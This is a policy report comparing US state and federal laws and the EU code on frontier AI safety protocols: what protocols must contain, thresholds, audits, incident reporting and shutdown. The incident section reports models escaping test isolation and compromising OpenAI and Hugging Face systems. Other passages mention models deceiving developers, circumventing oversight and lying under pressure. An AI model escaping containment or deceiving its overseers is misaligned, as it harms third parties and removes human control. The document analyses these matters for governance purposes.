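# Safety and security protocols for frontier AI developers: what they must contain, how revisions are recorded, and what the public may see

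## What is a safety and security protocol, and who must have one?

A safety and security protocol is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains how it will keep the model from contributing to catastrophic harm. It typically names the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, the results that would trigger extra safeguards, and the people in the company who decide whether to release the model. For example, a developer might say that it will not release any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until the safeguards against that use have passed a set test. Several large developers have written such documents voluntarily since 2023. California law now requires them, New York law will require them from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar statute.

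Different laws use different names for this document, but this report calls them all "protocols". SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "safety and security protocol". SB 53, a narrower California law from 2025, uses "frontier AI framework", which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The technical part covers matters such as testing and the security of model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The organisational part covers who approves a decision and who is accountable for it.

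A statutory protocol differs from a company policy because the law requires the developer to follow it, even though the developer still writes most of the rules. Gluck explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that a large developer must implement, comply with and publish its framework, and that California's Attorney General may sue a developer that breaks its own rules for up to $1 million per violation.

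SB 53 limits the document's subject to catastrophic risk, which it defines by scale and by cause. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must reach more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
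- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Losses in share value do not count, and neither does harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in similar form. The protocol therefore does not cover biased hiring decisions, defamation or most consumer harms. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and a model using deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows materially higher risk.

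### Full copy, published copy and regulator's copy

A protocol can exist in several versions at once. The developer keeps the full copy and posts the published copy on its website, after removing any passages the law allows it to withhold, such as trade secrets. The regulator's copy is whatever a public authority holds or may demand to see, and its completeness depends on the statute. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the full copy on request. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that cut anything from its published copy would have to send the full copy to the Department of Commerce.

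Once an authority holds a copy, public-records law applies to it. Laws such as the California Public Records Act and New York's Freedom of Information Law let anyone request documents held by a public body. The body must hand them over unless an exemption allows or requires it to withhold them.

### From company policies to statutes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company that missed the date or later weakened its framework faced criticism but no legal penalty.

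SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made the protocol compulsory and added much heavier duties. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage of certain kinds, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Before training a model, they would have needed a way to shut it down completely, and from 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Penalties for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for repeat violations.

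The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

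Newsom then turned to a group of academics and policy experts, whose California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the report's approach as a response to the dilemma that regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, while regulating too late leaves the public exposed. The report proposed letting companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

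SB 53 put that approach into law. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept the computing threshold that was central to SB 1047, so it did not address his complaint about small but dangerous models. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audit, which together made up most of the earlier bill's substance. It kept the duties to write, follow and publish a protocol, along with incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Because the law requires no audit, the checking that the report called for depends largely on what companies disclose and what their employees are willing to report.

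New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembled SB 1047 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It required a "safety and security protocol" and forbade the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that it be amended, as is common in New York. The amendments replaced much of the text with SB 53's, so the definitions of catastrophic risk and the required contents of the framework are now almost identical in the two states. Gluck identifies some remaining differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, against California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, write detailed rules.

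Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which restored independent audits, an element that California had given up. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of compliance with frontier AI safeguards, beginning in 2028. In the same article, Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation. The similarity between the state laws is therefore weak evidence that legislators reached the same answer independently.

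The table gives the position at 4 December 2026.

| Law or bill | Name of the document | Who must have one | Status | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety and security protocol | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some costly modified versions | Passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier AI framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual group revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
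| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier AI framework; "safety and security protocol" as first passed | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Signed 19 December 2025; since amended | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers, on the pattern of SB 53 | Enacted 2026 | Audit duty from 2028 |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Safety and Security Framework | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Published July 2025; voluntary | Underlying AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
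| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Frontier AI framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Introduced 23 July 2026; not enacted | Framework due one year after enactment at the earliest |

Unlike the other entries, the EU code is one accepted way of showing compliance with a separate law, the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must use other means to show the European Commission that it complies.

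### How the thresholds work

The American laws first ask how much computation went into a model. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model that uses one trillion parameters on every token would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

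6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

SB 53 counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer".

Legislators chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers can obtain the same abilities with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold then excludes models it was meant to cover. California's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The federal bill would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but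 not lower it, so a dangerous model below the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress acted.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. It requires a protocol only from "large frontier developers", those whose group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. The revenue test spares small firms the cost of a full protocol, but revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with billions in investment and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world without needing a protocol.

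The FRONTIER Act is meant to narrow that gap. It lowers the revenue floor to $50 million and adds a $1 billion spending test, both measured over the preceding 36 months. Because a developer must meet both tests, a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework duty. The bill would also require "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

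New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research. According to Gluck, SB 53 has neither limit. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, which must publish a list of the filers. California has no such register, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a privately held company has crossed the revenue threshold.

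### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could undo much of this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The White House then tried an executive order and a legislative framework, neither of which is a statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of that draft.

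As introduced, the bill has a narrower preemption clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, external auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that deploy AI and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, which suggests that it covers existing laws despite the word "new." On that reading, the federal duty to publish a protocol would replace the state ones.

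The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses the clause's effect on stricter states. Under her "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal act would survive, and the act would override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

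A federal floor would be harder to apply than it sounds, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one on some points and looser on others. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than the 72 hours in the federal bill as introduced, but someone would still have to decide whether to compare single provisions or whole statutes.

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by 4 December 2026. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. More states may act in the meantime. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah bill with thresholds like California's died this year after the White House called it "unfixable", and that its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session.

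## What must the protocol contain?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its protocol, and its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed nine. The lists reflect different purposes for the document. SB 1047 imposed direct duties, such as keeping a model secure and being able to shut it down, and the protocol was partly a plan for meeting them. SB 53 has few such duties and instead requires a developer to describe how it approaches each subject and then do what it has described.

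*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), as the New York State Legislature first passed it, had five items. The amendments replaced them with SB 53's ten, changing one verb. Gluck notes that New York developers must describe how they "handle" each subject, where California's text has "approaches". The change may make no practical difference, Gluck thinks, although "handle" could signal that the regulator expects an account of actual practice. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, has nine items, most of them close to SB 53's.

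The table shows where each subject appears. Letters and numbers refer to items in each list. "Separate" means the law deals with the subject outside the list, in its own duty or ban.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | None | (1) | None | (A) |
| Capability thresholds | None | (2) | None | (B) |
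| Testing | (C), (D), (E) | (2), in part | (c) | (C) |
| Mitigations | (A), (G) | (3) | (a) | No item of its own |
| Decision to release | Separate ban | (4) | Separate ban | (D) |
| Security of model weights | Separate duty | (7) | (b) | (G) |
| Internal use | Separate ban | (4), (10) | Separate ban | (D) |
| Incident response | Separate reporting duty | (8) | Separate reporting duty | (H) |
| Shutdown | (H) and separate duty | None | None | None |
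| Outside assessment | Separate audit | (5) | None | (E) and separate audit |
| Governance | Separate duty | (9) | (e) | (I) |
| Changing the protocol | (I) | (6) | Separate annual review | (F) |

Two of SB 1047's items apply to more than one row. Item (B) required the developer to write its rules so that an outsider could check them. Item (F) required a detailed description of how the developer would meet every obligation in the bill, so the protocol would also have covered the separate duties.

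### Risks, thresholds and tests

A reader of a protocol first needs to know which harms the developer has considered. SB 53 sets these harms in its definition of catastrophic risk and does not require developers to look for others. SB 1047's definition of critical harm was more open because it included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The EU code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, which an American developer can usually leave out. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks.

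The protocol should then set capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own obligations change. A developer might set one threshold at helping a trained biologist work faster and a higher one at guiding a novice through the whole process. Item 2 of SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and allows several tiers. The statute does not set any threshold or require a numerical one. Under the stricter EU code, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and estimate when they expect to reach it, which gives the regulator some warning.

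SB 1047 did not list thresholds among the protocol's required contents. It relied on a legal standard, "unreasonable risk", and required a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model posed such a risk.

The protocol should explain what the developer's tests measure, which version of the model they cover, and when they take place. Three of SB 1047's nine items covered testing. They required the developer to test both the model and its derivatives, including copies modified by other people, and to describe in detail how the tests dealt with changes made after training. Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it further, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and a test of the original model would miss the resulting abilities. Under item (E), the description also had to cover the possibility that someone might use the model to create another model covered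 by the bill.

The RAISE Act as first passed had a similar list. It also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Gluck's comparison lists no equivalent in the amended act. It also finds that neither New York nor California expressly requires any particular test, which leaves open how much testing is enough to comply. Both laws use the word "assessments", which could apparently cover a trial with human volunteers, an automated quiz or a review of published research.

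The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was stricter on this point. It would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and state how far outsiders could reproduce the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted list contains neither requirement.

SB 53 adds one subject that SB 1047's list lacked. Item 1 requires the developer to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This requirement has little force while such standards are few and general. But once a developer commits in its protocol to following a particular standard, it must comply with that commitment like any other.

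### Safeguards, release and internal use

A mitigation is a measure that reduces a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. The protocol should connect each test result to the mitigations that follow from it. Item 3 of SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments. SB 1047 required measures that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. The first version of the RAISE Act required protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. The FRONTIER Act has no item on applying mitigations, but two of its other items refer to "such mitigation", so a line may have been accidentally omitted in drafting.

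The protocol should also show how the developer decides whether to release a model. Under item 4 of SB 53, the developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy". It need not name the person who decides or promise to hold back a model that fails its tests. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act included a ban on releasing such a model if the risk was unreasonable. Under the EU code, which falls between these designs, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit to going ahead only when a model meets them. They must also state whether and how outside bodies, including governments, influence the decision.

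The security section of the protocol covers theft and sabotage. A useful one identifies the attackers the developer is preparing for and describes the measures against them. Item 7 of SB 53 covers the protection of unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", so it includes theft by employees. SB 1047 directly required developers to have reasonable security in place before training began, including protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with large resources. The EU code requires signatories to define a security goal that identifies the kinds of attacker their measures should withstand.

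Many of the same dangers arise before release, when a developer may use a new model for its own software and research. Item 4 of SB 53 applies to a decision to use a model "extensively internally", and item 10 requires the developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent its oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar reporting duty but no equivalent of item 10. Its framework need only cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally.

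SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no separate item on internal use because their bans already covered it. Under both texts, a developer could train and evaluate an unreasonably risky model but could not use it in its own business.

### Incidents and shutdown

A protocol should explain how staff will recognise that something has gone wrong and what they will do next. Item 8 of SB 53 covers "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The July 2025 draft called for the steps the developer would take, the people it would notify and the timeline for doing so, but the enacted item leaves those details to the developer.

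The legal definition of an incident narrows the item further. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would therefore count only if it deceived its developer in the way the statute describes or if the damage reached the scale of a catastrophic risk.

A similar incident occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Lawyers could argue over whether such an escape meets SB 53's deception clause, which excludes evaluations designed to provoke the behaviour.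 The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this difficulty by covering any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

Only SB 1047's list includes shutdown. Item (H) required the developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The definition excluded copies controlled by others, so the duty would have done little about a model whose weights the developer had already published. The bill also required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

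In July 2025, the Assembly committee considering SB 53 proposed a much lighter rule, requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in their control. The committee stressed that the rule would not require them to be able to do so. SB 53's final list has no item on shutdown.

### Outside assessment, governance and changes

Item 5 of SB 53 covers the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well mitigations work. The developer should explain who the third parties are, what access they get and at what stage they are involved. But the item does not require developers to hire them, and a developer that seldom does could apparently comply by saying so.

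The July 2025 committee amendments would have set a firmer rule by requiring annual compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of those audits among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement. The EU code requires independent external evaluators as well as internal ones, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified external evaluator.

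The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside assessment. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own protocol. The auditor would describe any material deviations and examine whether the senior staff responsible for the protocol had real authority. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether the protocol and the safeguards were good enough, and to report at least every six months.

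Governance rules concern who is responsible for implementing the protocol. SB 1047 required the developer to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors complied, and the first RAISE Act put the same requirement in the protocol itself. Item 9 of SB 53 requires only "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", so a developer could comply by describing a committee without identifying anyone accountable for its decisions.

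A protocol must also contain the procedure for changing it. SB 1047 required a detailed description of that procedure. SB 53 requires the developer to state what triggers an update and how it decides that a modified model differs enough from the original to need a new transparency report. Without such a procedure, a manager could relax a threshold just before a release and still claim to have followed the protocol.

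### Describing an approach or stating a checkable rule

SB 1047 required the protections in a protocol to be good enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care (item (A)). It also required the developer to state its rules objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party "to readily ascertain" whether it had followed them (item (B)). A protocol can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, a rule that blocks release only if a model answers every question in a weapons exam correctly is easy to check but provides almost no protection. A promise to use the best available safeguards sets a high standard, but an auditor would have little to measure.

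SB 53 requires neither. The committee analysis of the July 2025 draft acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", though that draft still required specific detail. The final text is looser. The Legislature's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet each developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and vocabulary. The findings also state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the provisions on protocols do not make due care a duty.

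The argument for SB 1047's design is that if any competent outsider can tell whether a developer has followed its own rules, the Attorney General does not have to rely on the developer's account. The reasonable care standard then prevents the developer from choosing rules too weak to matter. Courts already apply this standard in negligence cases, comparing a defendant's conduct with that of a careful person in the same position.

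Critics can reply that the comparison needs an established practice, which frontier developers have not had time to form. SB 1047 also required the protocol before initial training began, when the developer could only guess at the model's abilities. A precise test might be out of date by the time training ended. The bill partly addressed this by requiring an annual review and allowing changes, but a developer that often revised its tests would have had to show each time that the new version still met the standard of care.

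SB 53's defenders see its flexibility as a way to learn. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. On this view, fixing the protocol's contents in law now could lock in poor tests. In his veto message, quoted in the committee analysis, Newsom had similarly asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

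The weakness of that argument is that the law gives developers an incentive to write vaguely. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own protocol, so a precise promise creates much more legal risk than a vague one. A company's lawyers have good reason to replace "will" with "may" and a number with "appropriate". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, which bars a developer from claiming to run tests that it does not run, but a vague statement is rarely false. If many developers write vaguely, the law will also produce less of the evidence that is supposed to justify its flexibility. Newsom himself wrote in the veto message that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but under SB 53 their clarity depends largely on how each company drafts its protocol.

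Regulators could supply the missing detail. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for protocols, with a review at least once a year. New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to set similar requirements. Either regulator could update the requirements faster than a legislature can.

The FRONTIER Act also proposes a substantive standard for the very largest developers, but a different one from reasonable care. Mitigation would be acceptable if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose that a model would bring $200 billion in expected benefits and had a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss would be:

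0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion

On a simple reading, the model passes easily, but reasonable care probably depends on whether the developer could have reduced that chance at modest cost. If a $50 million safeguard would have halved the risk, a developer that skipped it would struggle to show that it had been careful, however large the benefits.

### A threshold clause, written twice

An invented example shows how much depends on drafting. Suppose a developer's protocol contains this clause:

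> We conduct appropriate evaluations of our models for dangerous biological capabilities and apply additional safeguards where warranted before release.

The clause describes an approach, so a developer could argue that it partly satisfies items 2 and 3 of SB 53. But an investigator would find it very hard to prove a breach, because the developer decides which evaluations are appropriate and when safeguards are warranted. Almost any conduct short of doing nothing would comply. The clause would have failed item (B) of SB 1047, because no third party could readily ascertain whether the developer had followed it.

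The same developer could write:

> The Head of Safety Testing runs Test B-4 on every model before anyone outside the testing team uses it, and again whenever further training adds 10 per cent to the computing power used to train it. In the test, 60 people without laboratory training work on a fixed planning task. Half use the model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only a web search. Graders who do not know which group a person belongs to score each plan from 0 to 100. The model crosses the threshold if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups is 10 points or more. If it does, the company does not release the model until the safeguards in section 6 pass Test B-7. The Head of Safety Testing signs the result, files the scores, the test version and the decision within five working days, and keeps them for five years after the company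 withdraws the model.

The new clause has a trigger (first use outside the testing team, or a set amount of further training), a defined test, a responsible officer, a consequence and a record. An auditor could compare the date on the file with the release date, recalculate the result from the scores and ask the named officer about any gap.

The sentence about the confidence interval may look fussy, but it can decide the outcome. A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance differences between small groups. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 30 is roughly:

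1.96 × 15 × √(2/30) ≈ 7.6 points

Suppose the people using the model score 4 points higher on average, with an interval from about −4 to 12. The upper end is above 10, so the model crosses the threshold and the developer must hold it back. If the clause had referred only to "a 10-point improvement", the developer could have cited the average of 4 and gone ahead. Both readings are defensible, so the protocol has to choose between them before the result comes in.

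Precision also has drawbacks. A developer that tested 58 volunteers instead of 60 would be in breach, even if the difference had no effect on safety. A procedure for approving and recording small departures could reduce that risk. The detail might also help someone prepare a model to pass the test. And a checkable clause can still be weak, since the developer could have set the threshold at 40 points instead of 10. A compliance audit would not catch that without a substantive standard, such as reasonable care or a minimum set by a regulator.

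### Proposals to tighten the contents

Pressure to strengthen SB 53 grew after the incidents of summer 2026, some of it from the industry. In August, OpenAI called for the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company specified monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing internal controls.

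OpenAI's proposal addresses a gap in SB 53. The law's security item concerns people who might steal or alter the weights, while the Hugging Face intrusion came from models acting during a test. Item 10 covers models that circumvent oversight, but only as part of internal use, and a developer might argue that an evaluation is something else. The proposal would remove that doubt. But it is narrow. It closely tracks an incident that had already embarrassed the company, and in the quoted passages OpenAI does not ask for a duty of reasonable care or for rules that outsiders can check. Even so, it was a change of position for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

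In September, Newsom went further with an executive order telling state agencies to prepare new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. A panel of four outside experts advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. The report's central proposal reverses the design of SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and independent bodies should test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.

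Under the report's proposal, those independent bodies would write the precise tests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their full findings. In the example above, the state might set the standard that a model must not help novices plan a biological attack, and a verification organisation would design something like Test B-4, so the developer could no longer choose its own 10-point or 40-point threshold.

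Several other recommendations would add to what developers must document or disclose, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* sets out:

- Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency. SB 1047's item (H) asked for a description of the conditions, alongside the bill's separate duty to have the ability.
- The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and more kinds of incident would qualify.
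- Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The last item concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The state would also gain the power to cap the practice. SB 1047's item (E) had called for developers to consider whether someone could use a model to create another one, but the bill set no cap.

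The state could also order a shutdown. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. This power would make the shutdown section of a protocol much more important, because officials would depend on the developer's procedure working. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, stresses that a company's own AI systems must not be able to compromise the shutdown mechanism.

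The recommendations rely heavily on the quality of the verifiers. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. CalMatters reports that the panel proposed licences that the state could revoke, and asked California to consider assigning evaluators instead of letting companies choose them. State assignment would weaken the commercial tie between auditors and companies but would not increase the number of people qualified to do the work, and the July 2025 committee thought the auditing industry was too young to meet demand from a mandate before 2030.

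Early reactions were favorable, though the governor's office chose which ones to circulate. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reproduces praise from LawAI, a legal research group, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier AI auditing and so has a professional interest in the subject. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. The recommendations are not binding unless legislators act on them. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on a bill after taking office in January.

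## Are the published protocols specific enough to check?

The published protocols are only partly specific enough to check. Outsiders can test some of the largest developers' commitments, such as a numerical limit on a named benchmark, against public facts. Many other commitments depend on the developer's own view of what is "material" or "feasible". Precise wording has not prevented disputes, because developers have argued that a rule did not apply to the model in question.

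It is not always obvious which document to check. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. She describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. If that is right, the commitments California can enforce are weaker than Anthropic's voluntary ones. This is a critic's reading, since Gallagher writes for the newsletter of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on broken safety promises.

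### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and the "High" and "Critical" levels trigger extra safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a coding model released in February, defines a model as having High capability in hacking if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

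Nobody can measure the removal of a bottleneck directly, so OpenAI relies on three tests:

- capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string
- CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications that the model must find and exploit
- Cyber Range, a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

A model must do well on all three tests to count as High, but OpenAI does not treat that as sufficient proof. For earlier models, the company's Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the results alongside other evidence and decided whether the model was High. An outsider with the scores and pass marks could check whether a model passed the tests, but not the judgement that followed.

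The scores can also be close. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to rate High. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90 per cent and the old one 87. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, three times each. If both models faced the same set, the difference comes to about three attempts:

0.03 × 34 × 3 ≈ 3

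The classification drew on Cyber Range as well as those three attempts. But a developer that wanted a different classification would only need to change the numbers slightly.

xAI's protocol has a much simpler threshold. In August 2025 the company committed not to deploy a model that lies more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model and the benchmark can check that. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. The number was clear, but xAI could still dispute which models it covered.

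A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent and so passed. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error at that level is about 3 points:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

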